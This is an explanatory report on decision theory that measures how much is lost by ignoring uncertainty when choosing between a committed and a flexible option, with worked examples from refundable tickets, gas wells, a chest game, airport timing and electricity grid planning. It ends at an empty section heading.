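# When ignoring uncertainty costs little: choosing between a committed and a flexible option in a volatile environment

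## What is the choice, and what does it mean to ignore uncertainty?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Many of its problems involve choosing between an option that commits now and one that leaves something to decide later, usually at a higher price. Suppose, for example, that a traveller books a flight before knowing whether the trip will happen. The airline offers a non-refundable ticket at $200 and a refundable one at $250. The seat is worth $500 to the traveller if the trip goes ahead and nothing if it falls through.

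The non-refundable ticket is a *committed option*, which leaves no further choice once the traveller has taken it. (The traveller can still stay at home, but gets no money back.) The refundable ticket is a *flexible option*, which costs $50 more and lets the traveller decide later whether to fly or cancel.

The tickets can be compared by their *expected value*, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. If the chance of travelling is 90 percent, the non-refundable ticket has an expected value of 0.9 × $500 − $200 = $250. The refundable ticket has an expected value of 0.9 × ($500 − $250) = $225, since cancelling costs nothing, so the non-refundable ticket is better. At a 50 percent chance, the figures are $50 and $125, and the refundable ticket is better. The extra $50 buys a $250 refund if the trip falls through. The *value of flexibility* is how much more an option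 is worth because a later choice can respond to what one has learned. Here it is $250 times the chance of cancelling. It exceeds the $50 surcharge when that chance is above 20 percent, which is the surcharge divided by the refundable price.

The same arithmetic applies to real prices. *Sticky price for declining risk* (Lacetera, Piga and Zirulia, 2024) examined about 25 million hotel room postings from France, Britain, the United States and Canada, and found that the refundable rate carried a surcharge of roughly 10–15 percent of the full price. A guest who cares only about expected value is better off paying it if their chance of cancelling is higher than that. The surcharge hardly moved as check-in approached, although most guests must know by then whether they are going. The paper's explanation is that hotels profit from guests who overestimate their chance of cancelling. The pattern in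 air fares is closer to what one would expect. *Price Discrimination through Refund Contracts in Airlines* (Escobari and Jindapon, 2008) found that on 96 American routes with a single carrier, the gap between refundable and non-refundable fares shrank towards departure. So the price of flexibility does not reliably indicate how much it is worth to a particular buyer.

The cheap ticket is a commitment because of its *irreversibility*. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost–benefit analysis, defines an irreversible decision as one that commits resources or generates costs that nobody can later recover. A steel plant fits this definition well because, as Pindyck (1990) observed in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, it can only make steel. If demand for steel falls, selling the plant to another steel company recovers little. Office equipment and trucks fit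 it partly, since their resale value is well below what they cost. Even a non-refundable air ticket is seldom a total loss. According to Ohio State University's *What is the difference between refundable and non‑refundable airfare?*, airlines generally turn a cancelled one into credit for a later trip, with an expiry date. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) complained in *Irreversibility* that the word remains poorly defined, because time runs one way and any loss is in a sense irreversible. He separated the loss of flexibility from the loss of something unique. Here, irreversibility means the loss of flexibility, which comes in degrees.

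These sums, like the rest of the report, assume a *risk-neutral* chooser, who ranks options by expected value alone and would as soon take $50 for certain as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Flexibility is still valuable to such a chooser because it lets them act on news. A risk-averse chooser would also care how widely the results spread, including results that no later choice could affect. Risk aversion need not favour the flexible option. In an example from Escobari and Jindapon, a risk-averse buyer with an even chance of using a $500 seat would pay up to $360 for a non-refundable ticket whose expected value is $250.

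### The order of events

The tickets share a structure with much larger decisions. In *Decision Flexibility*, Chávez and Shachter (1995) describe it as a commitment decision, followed by evidence, a revision decision if the commitment allows one, and then the outcome. Their example is a party, which is worth $100 outdoors in sunshine and nothing outdoors in rain. Indoors it is worth $40 in sunshine and $50 in rain, and on the porch $90 and $20. With a 70 percent chance of sun, the best firm commitment is outdoors, worth $70 on average. But the host can also choose the porch for now, pay $1 on the day for a forecast that is right nine times in ten, and then spend $5 moving the tables to the garden if the forecast is sun or into the house if it is rain. Keeping the choice open in this way is worth about $73 on average, about $3 more than the best firm commitment.

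Without the forecast, the porch would not be the best option, because it is worth only $69 as a final choice. It would also not be the best option if the forecast did not change the host's plan. If moving the tables cost $20 and the other figures stayed the same, the host would do best to stay on the porch whatever the forecast, and the dollar spent on the forecast would be wasted. Information has value only if it arrives before the final choice and could change it. Chávez and Shachter make the related point that an option to revise is usefully flexible only if revising can yield more value than the chooser could have had otherwise.

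Often the flexible option is simply to wait. In the OECD's example, a forest cleared for farmland cannot become forest again, so waiting lets people learn more about what the forest is worth before they decide. Waiting gains nothing if they will never learn more. In Pindyck's numerical example, a firm can build a factory for $800 that will make one widget a year for ever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building now brings a net gain of $300 in today's money. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen brings $386, after allowing for the lost year of sales. Pindyck stresses that this $86 advantage exists only if the firm cannot undo the investment and can still invest next year, so a firm that had to build now or never should build now.

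### Three kinds of randomness

The price of widgets is uncertain, but the firm sees the new price before it has to decide. Other uncertainty is not resolved before the decision. Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, distinguish three kinds of uncertainty, each with an example from travel and a version in a game. Players move down a branching tree of treasure chests, going left or right at each step and collecting points. Each chest is labelled with a number from 1 to 9.

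*Volatility* is change in the values of outcomes between the first decision and when one receives them. For example, someone planning a trip can leave the outdoor activities open until the weather forecast settles. In the game, the computer redraws some of the chests further down after each move and shows their new labels, so the player can move towards whatever now looks best.

*Unreliable information* about an outcome contains errors that are not corrected before the last choice. An outdated list of restaurants is an example. In the game, some chests are "mystery" chests, whose labels are meaningless. The player learns that a chest is a mystery chest only after opening it, when it is too late to use that knowledge, and it doesn't help in judging any other chest.

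The remaining kind of uncertainty is *imperfect control* over one's own actions, as when maintenance work diverts an underground train to a station the passenger didn't intend. The game sometimes flips the player's move from left to right or vice versa. The chests' values are fixed and visible from the start.

Only volatility gives the player new information about the outcomes while there are still choices to make, which is why it can make an open path more valuable. Remaining choices also help when control is imperfect, because after a slip the player can still aim for the best chest within reach, but the player learns nothing new about what the chests contain.

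This division differs from a more familiar one in engineering, between uncertainty that further study could reduce and uncertainty that it could not. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, give the strength of a levee as an example of the first and the highest future water level as an example of the second. For a choice made in stages, when the uncertainty will be resolved matters more than whether study could reduce it. No study can reveal next month's weather today, but a traveller who can still change plans next month will see the weather by then.

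### Choosing as if the figures were certain

*Ignoring uncertainty*, or *determinizing*, means replacing every uncertain quantity by one figure, its average or its latest reading, and then choosing as if that figure were certain. In symbols, let $x$ stand for the uncertain quantities and $u(d,x)$ for what option $d$ brings if they turn out to be $x$. For a flexible option, $u(d,x)$ includes the best later choice once $x$ is known. The standard rule is to pick the option with the highest expected payoff, and the chooser who ignores uncertainty picks the option with the highest payoff at the single figure $\bar{x}$:

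$$d^{*}=\arg\max_{d}\,\mathbb{E}[u(d,x)], \qquad d^{0}=\arg\max_{d}\,u(d,\bar{x}).$$

For the refundable ticket, $u$ is the larger of $x-250$ and zero, where $x$ is what the seat turns out to be worth. The refund is worth exactly the difference between the average of $u$ and the value of $u$ at the average $x$. In the widget case, next year's average price is $100, the same as today's. If that price were certain, waiting would delay a $300 gain by a year, making it worth $273 today, so a firm that treats the average price as certain builds at once.

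A chest's average value can be quite different from its latest reading. Suppose a chest is labelled 9 and has an even chance of being redrawn before the player reaches it. A redrawn chest averages 5, so this one is worth 7 on average, but a player who goes by the label counts it as 9. Using the average gives the right value for that one chest but still leaves out the player's chance to turn towards a better one.

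A chooser who ignores uncertainty still responds to news when it comes. A traveller with a refundable ticket would cancel it if the trip fell through, whatever their reasons for buying it. In a problem with only two choices, ignoring uncertainty can therefore do harm only through the choice made before the news. In longer problems, the chooser can repeat the same procedure at every step. Control engineers call this certainty equivalent control. *Certainty Equivalence Control-Based Heuristics in Multi-Stage Convex Stochastic Optimization Problems* (2023), following the textbook author Dimitri Bertsekas, defines it as taking at each stage the action that would be best if some or all of the uncertain quantities took their expected values.

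### Wrong value, wrong choice, real loss

Someone who ignores uncertainty may misstate what an option is worth, may choose the wrong option, and may lose a lot by that choice. The ticket example shows how much these problems differ. The table gives expected values in dollars for a traveller who replaces the seat's uncertain worth with its average.

| Chance of travelling | Non-refundable ticket | Refundable ticket | Refundable ticket, ignoring uncertainty | Ticket bought | Loss |
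|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 250 | 225 | 200 | Non-refundable (right) | 0 |
| 78% | 190 | 195 | 140 | Non-refundable (wrong) | 5 |
| 50% | 50 | 125 | 0 | Non-refundable (wrong) | 75 |

At 90 percent the traveller undervalues the refundable ticket by $25 but still buys the right one. At 78 percent the traveller undervalues it by $55 and buys the wrong ticket, but loses only $5. The mistake is expensive only in the 50 percent case. The loss from a wrong choice is the value of flexibility minus its $50 price, so it is always smaller than the valuation error. Decision analysts call the average loss from choosing by single figures the *expected value of including uncertainty*.

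The separation matters in practice because analysts often measure how much an uncertain factor changes an estimate rather than whether it could change the choice. Swiss planners had to pick one of three underground sites for nuclear waste, based partly on the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Straub and colleagues point out that some uncertain factors may shift this probability considerably without changing which site is chosen, while others with a smaller effect on the probability may be more likely to change the choice.

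A wrong choice can also be nearly harmless. In *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, Felli and Hazen (1999) argued that analysts should ask of an uncertain input, "How likely and with what effect?" They reexamined a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer, in which surgery followed by radiation came out best, at 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts had judged the recommendation sensitive to five inputs. Felli and Hazen calculated that learning the true value of any one of them before choosing would add, on average, less than 1.2 percent of the 108 weeks (this gain is the input's *expected value of perfect information*). They had to supply the probability distributions themselves, from ranges in the published analysis, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. But the result agrees with Felli and Hazen (1998), who reported that in medical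 decisions more generally, the payoff often changes little when the decision changes.

There is a simple ceiling on the loss. If no option's value is off by more than some amount $\epsilon$, the chooser can prefer the worse of two options only when their true values lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other, and so cannot lose more than $2\epsilon$. Over a long run of decisions the ceiling is much higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a result by Singh and Yee for a chooser who always takes what looks best by the mistaken values:

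$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight on next period's value relative to this period's. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the ceiling is 198 times the error. That is a worst case, and it says little about what usually happens.

The gap in value between the options is a better guide to typical losses. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) considers random errors in estimated values. When the gap is large compared with the errors, the chooser nearly always picks the right option, and when the gap is very small, the wrong option is almost as good. Errors do harm when they are about as large as the gap and neither is small. Unlike these errors, the mistake over the tickets is not random. The traveller who plugs in an average never overvalues the refund, so when the committed ticket is the better buy, the error pushes towards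 the right choice and does no harm.

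## When does volatility change the choice between committing and staying flexible?

Someone who can still choose after learning more can take the best option still available. Suppose two restaurants each have an even chance, independently of each other, of being good (worth 8) or poor (worth 2) on a given night. A diner who books one in advance gets 5 on average. A diner who can check both that night and then choose gets 8 unless both are poor, which happens one time in four, so keeping the choice open is worth 6.5 on average.

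The same holds for any two outcomes, $X$ and $Y$. The better of them is never worse than $X$, so its average cannot be below the average of $X$, and likewise for $Y$. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(X,Y)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[X],\,\mathbb{E}[Y]).$$

The average of the better of two outcomes is at least as high as the better of their averages, and the two are equal only if one outcome is always at least as good as the other. Ross (2003), in *Useful Bounds on the Expected Maximum of Correlated Normal Variables*, derives this inequality from Jensen's inequality, by which the average value of a convex function (one whose graph is straight or curves upwards) is at least its value at the average input. Taking the maximum is a convex function. Savage (2026), in *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta*, complains that most of the mathematicians and statisticians he asks have heard of Jensen's inequality but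 can't tell him what it means. He calls the mistake of plugging in averages the "flaw of averages", also the title of his 2009 book.

The inequality can describe a loss as well as a gain. A project that needs ten programmers takes as long as the slowest of them. In an example from Savage's book, recounted in The Objective Standard's review *The Flaw of Averages*, each programmer expects to need between three and nine months, and six on average. If each is as likely to be late as early, the chance that all ten finish within six months is less than one in a thousand. Here the maximum is a delay that nobody chose, whereas volatility helps the holder of a flexible option because the holder picks the outcome with the higher value.

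### The option not to pump

Savage's best-known example of a flexible option is a gas well that holds a million units of gas. Each unit costs $9.50 to pump and sell, and the price of gas averages $10, so at the average price the well is worth $500,000. According to O'Reilly's *Real Options*, a chapter of Savage's book, the well is worth $1 million on average, because the owner can leave the gas in the ground when the price is below $9.50. The gain depends on how the price varies. The Objective Standard describes a simpler version in which the price is either $7.50 or $12.50. The owner makes nothing at the lower price and $3 million at the higher, for an average of $1.5 million.

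A contract that obliged the owner to pump at any price would be worth only $500,000 on average, however much the price moved, because the losses at low prices would offset the extra gains at high ones. The right not to pump would add nothing if the price moved too little to change the owner's decision. For example, if the price could only be $9.60 or $10.40, the owner would pump in both cases.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) proves a general version of both points in a model of firms deciding when to adopt AI. Widening the spread of future values without changing their average never makes waiting to decide less valuable. It doesn't change the value of committing now if the payoff from committing rises linearly with the uncertain quantity. Waiting becomes more valuable only if the extra spread puts outcomes on both sides of the point at which the later decision would change.

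The straight-line condition matters because volatility can change the value of a committed option whose payoff is curved. An engineering lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses a design whose performance is $x^2+2$, where $x$ is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. Performance is 6 when $x$ equals its average of 2, but average performance is about 6.67. *A Measure of Decision Flexibility* (Shachter and Mandelbaum, 2013) discusses a related case from the economist George Stigler, who compared two factories in 1939. One can reach a lower cost, but its cost is more sensitive to an uncertain quantity such as output. The other may be cheaper on average if output varies a lot, even though the manager has nothing left to decide. The paper calls this "robust" flexibility, and calls flexibility that comes from being able to react "adaptive". Here, only adaptive flexibility counts as flexibility, so both factories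 are committed options.

Keeping a choice open cannot hurt a single decision maker if it costs nothing, because they can later do whatever they would have committed to. *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment* (2026) proves this for an organisation that can promise to operate forever, promise to close on a set date, or leave the matter to later boards. The proof assumes that one decision maker with unchanging aims makes all the decisions, and that nobody else behaves differently because the choice is open.

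*Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) relates the value of flexibility to how much information someone expects to receive, and applies the idea to holding liquid assets and delaying irreversible investments. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) includes a short proof that, if committing fixes the second decision as well as the first, someone who would stay flexible when expecting little information would also stay flexible when expecting more. Later information is useless to someone who has committed, so the expected value of committing stays the same however much information is coming, while the expected value of staying flexible can rise but not fall. The proof holds the initial uncertainty fixed and changes only how much of it is resolved before the second decision. Volatility is different because it gives the chooser more to find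 out.

### A game with three chests

These results show which option volatility favours, but not whether the effect is large enough to change the choice. An invented game, much smaller than the one Lei and colleagues gave their volunteers, lets us count how often it is. The player picks one of two sides. The committed side has one treasure chest, labelled $c$, and the flexible side has two, labelled $a$ and $b$. Each label is a whole number from 1 to 9 and shows how many points the chest holds. After the player picks a side, each chest has probability $q$ of getting a new random number from 1 to 9. The player sees the new labels and then opens one chest on the chosen side.

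A redrawn chest is worth 5 on average, so the committed side is worth

$$C=(1-q)\,c+5q.$$

There are three cases on the flexible side. If neither chest changes, the player takes the larger of $a$ and $b$. If both change, the player gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages $525/81$, or about 6.48. If only the chest labelled $b$ changes, the player gets the larger of $a$ and one random number. The random number is no higher than $a$ in $a$ cases out of nine, and then the player takes $a$; otherwise the player takes the new number. The average works out at $5+a(a-1)/18$, and the same formula with $b$ in place of $a$ covers the case where only the other chest changes. Weighting each case by its probability gives

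$$F=(1-q)^2\max(a,b)+q(1-q)\left[10+\frac{a(a-1)+b(b-1)}{18}\right]+6.48\,q^2.$$

Suppose the committed chest is labelled 7 and the two flexible chests are both labelled 6. With no volatility, the committed side is better by one point. This advantage shrinks as $q$ rises, and the flexible side becomes better once $q$ passes about 0.33. At $q=0.5$, the committed side is worth 6.00 and the flexible side 6.45.

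Now suppose the labels are 9 on the committed side and 5 and 5 on the flexible side. At $q=0.5$ the two sides are worth 7.00 and 5.93, so the player should still commit. The second chest adds about 0.93 points, nearly the same as the 0.95 before, but the gap it must offset is larger. The flexible side becomes better only when $q$ reaches about 0.70.

A player who ignored volatility would go by the labels and pick the committed side in both examples. Using the correct average for each chest would not help, because redrawing pulls every average towards 5 in the same proportion. The chest with the highest label therefore also has the highest average, unless $q$ is exactly 1.

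The table shows how a player who follows the three labels does on average across all 729 possible combinations of them. When $c$ equals the higher of $a$ and $b$, the player tosses a coin to choose a side.

| Chance of redrawing each chest | How often the player picks the wrong side | Average cost of a wrong pick | Average loss over all games | Best possible average score | Loss as a share of the best score |
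|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 0.36 | 0.02 | 6.91 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 14% | 0.47 | 0.065 | 6.64 | 1% |
| 75% | 31% | 0.68 | 0.21 | 6.49 | 3% |
| 100% | 34% | 1.48 | 0.50 | 6.48 | 8% |

Even when half of the chests change, a player who follows the labels loses only about 1 percent of the points. Nearly two-thirds of that loss comes from tossing a coin to break ties. A player who knew nothing about probability but always took the flexible side in a tie would lose 0.024 points per game instead of 0.065. When every chest changes, the labels are useless and the flexible side is always better by 1.48 points, but the player follows the labels to the committed side in about a third of games.

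### How much a second outcome adds

The game's numbers are particular to its chests, but a standard formula covers a wide range of similar choices. Suppose that the flexible option leads to two outcomes, and that the chooser will see both values before picking one. Their values follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curve. Let $d\ge 0$ be the difference between their averages and $s$ the standard deviation of the difference between their values, which measures how far that difference typically strays from $d$. The ability to pick later then adds

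$$w=s\left[\varphi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)-\frac{d}{s}\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)\right)\right]$$

to the value of the outcome with the better average. Here $\varphi(z)=e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$, and $\Phi(z)$ is the area under it to the left of $z$.

The outcome with the better average usually stays ahead, and the second outcome is then no use. Occasionally the second outcome overtakes it, and the chooser gains the difference. The average of that gain, counting zero when the second outcome stays behind, is $w$. The formula for $w$ follows from one that *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables* (Clark, 1961) gives for the expected maximum of two normal variables. Decision analysts know it as the unit normal loss integral, which *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi,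 2023) traces to Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s.

With $s=4$, the value of flexibility is 1.60 when the two averages are equal, 0.33 when they are 4 apart, and 0.03 when they are 8 apart. So a second outcome is worth having mainly when its average is close to the first's. If its average is two standard deviations lower, it adds almost nothing, because it rarely turns out to be better.

The formula can be close even when the values are not exactly normal. For two chests that are certain to change, $s=3.65$ and the formula gives 1.46, while the true figure is 1.48. For two chests labelled 6 at $q=0.5$, it gives 1.07 instead of 0.95. The error is larger because each chest has an even chance of keeping its value, which makes the distribution far from normal. The formula also fits the gas well if we treat not pumping as a second outcome worth exactly zero. A normally distributed price with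 a standard deviation of about $1.80 would make the well worth Savage's $1 million.

What counts is how much the outcomes move relative to each other. If their standard deviations are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, then

$$s^2=\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2.$$

If two normal outcomes have equal averages and standard deviations of 3, and they move independently, being able to choose the better one adds about 1.69 to the expected value. If their correlation is 0.9, it adds only about 0.54. Similarly, having a choice of two beaches on the same stretch of coast helps little when it rains, however changeable the weather. Ross describes a theorem by Vitale that extends the idea to any number of normal outcomes. If the average squared difference between every pair of outcomes increases and the averages stay the same, the expected value of the best outcome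 rises or stays the same.

Only movement that the chooser will see before the last choice counts toward $s$, and unreliable information adds nothing to it. If half the variance (the square of the standard deviation) will still be unresolved at the last choice, $s$ falls from 4 to 2.83 and the value of choosing between two equally good outcomes falls from 1.60 to 1.13.

Lee and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to a Canadian trial in which 449 patients with chronic lung disease received one, two or three inhaled drugs. Valuing a year of life in full health at $50,000, they estimated that the single-drug treatment was better than the triple by an average of $2,668 per patient, with a standard deviation of $4,645 for that estimate. With these figures, the formula gives a gain of about $820 per patient from learning the true difference before choosing between the two treatments. When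 they included the double-drug treatment, Lee and colleagues got $1,019 with an extended formula and $976 by repeatedly resampling the trial data. They warn that such formulas can mislead when the values are not close to normally distributed.

### The interval in which the choice changes

The value of flexibility can be large without affecting the decision. Suppose the gas well is for sale. A buyer who uses the average gas price values it at $500,000, while a buyer who counts the option not to pump values it at $1 million. Both would buy at $400,000, and neither would at $1.2 million. The first buyer undervalues the well by $500,000 whatever the asking price, but this leads to a wrong decision only if the price is between $500,000 and $1 million.

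The same goes for any choice between a committed and a flexible option. Let $L$ be the committed option's lead when the chooser replaces every uncertain quantity by its average, after taking account of any difference in price. Let $w$ be the value of flexibility. If $L$ is negative, the flexible option looks better and is better. If $L$ is greater than $w$, the committed option looks better and is better. The choice changes only if

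$$0<L<w,$$

and in that case someone who ignores uncertainty loses $w-L$.

In the chest game with labels 7, 6 and 6 at $q=0.5$, the committed side's average is 0.5 higher, but flexibility is worth 0.95, so a player who chooses by averages loses 0.45. With labels 9, 5 and 5, the lead is 2, which is outside the interval. The lead in Pindyck's widget factory example is well inside the interval, since building now is ahead by $27 at the average price, while being able to respond to the price is worth $113.

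The loss is largest when the two options appear to be tied. At $L=0$ the chooser sees no difference between them, but the flexible option is better by the full $w$. At the other end of the interval, the committed option looks clearly better but the two are equally good, so neither choice causes a loss. This is why the coin tosses caused so much of the loss in the chest game.

To find the average loss, one needs to know how often $L$ lands in the interval. Suppose that over many different decisions it is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width $R$ that contains the whole interval. The chance of a wrong choice is then $w/R$, and the average cost of a wrong choice is $w/2$, since the loss falls steadily from $w$ to zero across the interval. Multiplying the two gives

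$$\text{average loss}=\frac{1}{R}\int_0^w (w-L)\,dL=\frac{w^2}{2R}.$$

With $w=1.60$ and $R=20$, the chooser undervalues the flexible option by 1.60 in every decision but chooses wrongly in only 8 percent of them. The chooser loses 0.80 on each wrong choice, so the average loss is about 0.06 per decision, a twenty-fifth of the valuation error.

Because $w$ is squared, halving the value of flexibility cuts the total loss to a quarter. There are half as many wrong choices, and the average loss from each is half as large. Doubling the value of flexibility quadruples the total loss, as long as the interval still fits within the range.

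The loss in the chest game grew faster than that. Between $q=0.25$ and $q=1$, the value of having two chests labelled 6 nearly tripled, from 0.53 to 1.48, while the average loss became about 24 times as large, because volatility also reduces $R$. As the labels become less informative, the chests' averages move closer to 5. The committed side's lead can be anything from −4 to 4 points at $q=0.5$ and from −2 to 2 at $q=0.75$. At $q=1$ it is always zero, so a wrong choice loses the whole of $w$. Ignoring volatility therefore causes the largest loss when volatility both creates something to react to and removes the differences in averages that would otherwise have decided the choice.

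A rough allowance for flexibility removes most of the loss from ignoring it. Suppose the chooser adds a guess $g$ to the flexible option's value. The choice is then wrong only if the lead falls between $g$ and $w$, and the average loss becomes $(w-g)^2/(2R)$. A guess of half the true value eliminates three-quarters of the loss. Guessing too high is still better than ignoring flexibility if the guess is less than twice the true value.

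### When the loss is not small

The squared-loss argument concerns an average over many different decisions, most of which fall outside the interval. It doesn't apply to someone who keeps facing the same decision inside it. The traveller with a 50 percent chance of travelling, who lost $75 on average by buying the non-refundable ticket, would lose an average of $900 a year by buying one every month, because the mistake always goes in the same direction. This traveller would benefit from working out the better choice once and applying the answer every month.

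Some decisions are large enough to justify calculating the value of flexibility properly instead of relying on averages, even if they come up only once. One percent of a $10 billion project is $100 million, far more than the calculation costs.

Leads may also cluster near zero instead of spreading out evenly. A committee that has thrown out the obviously inferior options, for example, is left with close contenders. If $w$ is still 1.60 but the leads cover a range of only 4, the chooser is wrong 40 percent of the time and the average loss is 0.32, five times as large as before. Prices can also push leads toward zero, since a seller who knows roughly what flexibility is worth to buyers has little reason to charge far less.

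The value of flexibility can also be hard to estimate, and small estimates are the most sensitive to errors in $s$. When two outcomes are 4 apart on average, being able to choose between them adds 0.33 if $s$ is 4 but 1.58 if $s$ is 8. When they are 8 apart, the same change in $s$ raises the value from 0.03 to 0.67, about twenty times. Someone who underestimates $s$ may therefore dismiss an option well worth keeping. These calculations also assume a single later choice at a known date, so an investment that a firm can postpone indefinitely needs a different calculation.

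A flexible option needs no bonus on top of $w$ for being less brittle, as long as the analysis includes all the later choices and all the relevant uncertainty. Chávez and Shachter define an option's brittleness as the average amount by which it falls short of whatever would have been best in each case. They prove that the option with the highest expected value is also the least brittle, because the average of what would have been best is the same whichever option one takes, so the option with the highest average has the smallest average shortfall.

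No analysis can include everything. Chávez and Shachter imagine a planner who allows for a broken oar and a violent thunderstorm when taking missionaries across a river, but whose boat springs a leak and sinks. Shachter and Mandelbaum propose using the modelled uncertainty as a guide to what is missing, by widening the range of possible results and seeing which plan holds up best. They admit that the assumptions behind this are hard to justify. For a choice between a committed and a flexible option, a simple version is to recalculate $w$ with a larger $s$ and check whether the committed option still leads by more than the new $w$.

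## How is the cost of ignoring uncertainty measured, and how large is it in practice?

At a 78 percent chance of travelling, the traveller in the earlier example bought the wrong ticket and lost $5 on average. At 50 percent the loss was $75. These amounts are the *expected value of including uncertainty* (EVIU) for the two purchases. Max Henrion introduced the measure in his doctoral thesis in 1982, and Morgan and Henrion (2012), in *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know*, a book chapter first printed in 1990, gave it a fuller treatment. If $d^{*}$ is the best option over the whole distribution and $d^{0}$ is the one that looks best by single figures, then

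$$\text{EVIU}=\mathbb{E}[u(d^{*},x)]-\mathbb{E}[u(d^{0},x)].$$

The cost of ignoring uncertainty is the difference between the best average result any option achieves and the average result of the option that looks best when every uncertain quantity is set to a single figure. Both averages cover everything that might happen.

Both terms use the full distribution, so the payoff predicted by the single-figure analysis does not enter the EVIU, and an error in that prediction matters only if it changes the choice. The EVIU cannot be negative, because $d^{*}$ has the highest average payoff by definition. It measures the gain from taking uncertainty into account, whereas the expected value of perfect information measures the gain from removing it.

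### Catching a plane

In the standard example, a traveller must decide how long before departure to leave home. The drive to the airport typically takes 60 minutes, and about two times in three it takes between 46 and 78. The walk from the car park takes about 10 minutes, and the traveller must be at the gate about 30 minutes before departure. Each minute the traveller leaves earlier is one less minute at home, while missing the plane means losing about 400 minutes.

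A traveller who ignores uncertainty adds 60, 10 and 30, leaves 100 minutes ahead and expects to catch the plane. The average cost is actually 313.7 minutes, because this traveller misses the plane slightly more than half the time. The best plan is to leave 140 minutes ahead, which costs 151 minutes on average and cuts the chance of missing the plane to about 3 percent. The EVIU is the difference, 162.7 minutes. (The 60 and 10 are medians. Using averages instead would mean leaving about 102 minutes ahead, at an average cost of roughly 290.)

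The loss is large because being even slightly late wastes far more time than being early. Arriving at the gate ten minutes early wastes ten minutes, but arriving one minute late wastes nearly seven hours. The single-figure plan aims to arrive exactly on time, where a small extra margin helps most. Leaving 101 minutes ahead instead of 100 reduces the chance of missing the plane by about two and a half percentage points, which saves about ten minutes on average. At 140 minutes ahead, leaving another minute earlier saves only about the minute it uses, so there is no reason to leave earlier still.

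Now suppose that a plane leaves every hour and a traveller who misses one can board the next at no extra charge, losing only 60 minutes. The best plan is to leave about 112 minutes ahead, and a traveller who leaves 100 minutes ahead instead loses only about 3 minutes on average. The traffic is as unpredictable as before, but the EVIU has fallen by 98 percent. In a talk announced in RISK-ACADEMY's *Why consider uncertainty?*, Henrion made the general point that the EVIU depends on the structure of the decision and the loss function, as well as on the amount of uncertainty.

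### Decisions in stages

*Stochastic programming*, the branch of optimisation that deals with plans made in stages under uncertainty, has the same measure under another name. The operations researcher John Birge described the *value of the stochastic solution* (VSS) in 1982, the year of Henrion's thesis. Let $c(y,s)$ be the total cost if the planner takes first step $y$, the future turns out to be $s$, and the planner then does the best that $y$ still allows. If $y^{0}$ is the first step that looks best by single figures, then

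$$\text{VSS}=\mathbb{E}[c(y^{0},s)]-\min_{y}\,\mathbb{E}[c(y,s)].$$

For example, a town must choose between a small dam for $70 million and a large one for $100 million. The climate has a 25 percent chance of turning dry. If it does, the small dam will lead to shortages that cost another $100 million, while the large dam will always be enough. The small dam is enough at average rainfall, so a planner who goes by the average picks it. The next step is to keep that choice fixed and calculate its cost in each climate. The small dam costs $70 million if the climate stays wet and $170 million if it turns dry, an average of $95 million. The large dam costs $100 million in either case. The small dam is still cheaper on average, so the VSS is zero.

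Real studies do the same with thousands of variables. They differ in what they let the naive planner do after the first step, and this choice can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation.

### Power lines from Scotland

Van der Weijde and Hobbs (2011), in *Planning electricity transmission to accommodate renewables*, applied the measure to a simplified model of Great Britain's grid with seven regions and five possible upgrades. The planner chooses upgrades in 2010 and again in 2020, after one of six equally likely scenarios has occurred. The scenarios differ in demand, fuel and carbon prices, construction costs and renewable energy targets. Power companies decide what to build and where, partly in response to the transmission lines. The best choice in 2010 is to lay two offshore cables between Scotland and England for about £1.25 billion, which gives an expected cost of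 £123.6 billion for the whole system.

The study then modelled six planners, each of whom believed in a different scenario, chose the 2010 upgrades to suit it, and adjusted in 2020 after seeing what had happened. Three of them laid both cables and upgraded the existing lines across the border, each at a cost only £4 million above that of the best plan. A fourth laid one cable and upgraded the existing lines, which cost £7 million more than the best plan. A fifth laid one cable and did nothing else, which cost £111 million more. The sixth, who expected cheap conventional power, built nothing in 2010, which cost £487 million more. The average extra cost was £103 million.

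The £103 million is 0.08 percent of the system's £123.6 billion cost, but most of that cost is for power stations and fuel. It is about 8 percent of the money the planner was deciding how to spend. Such percentages depend heavily on how much the analyst includes in the total.

The losses were mostly small because three of the upgrades do nearly the same job, carrying power between Scotland and England. A planner who picks the wrong two still has most of what the country needs. The exception was building none of them, which left large amounts of Scottish wind power with no route south for ten years. Van der Weijde and Hobbs also calculated the cost of a different mistake, in which the planner considers all six scenarios but commits in 2010 to the upgrades for both decades. This cost only £27 million, so the freedom to wait was also worth little here.

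*Uncertainty-aware Power System Planning via Gradient Descent* (2026) found a similarly small loss relative to total cost. It compared investment plans that did and did not allow for forecast errors, with a target of 60 percent renewable electricity. Allowing for the errors raised investment by 39.5 percent but lowered total cost by 0.09 percent, mainly because the system was cheaper to run. However, the plan that ignored the errors reached only 52 percent renewables. An EVIU counts only what the analyst includes in the payoff, which in this case did not include missing the target.

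### When the average is a bad plan

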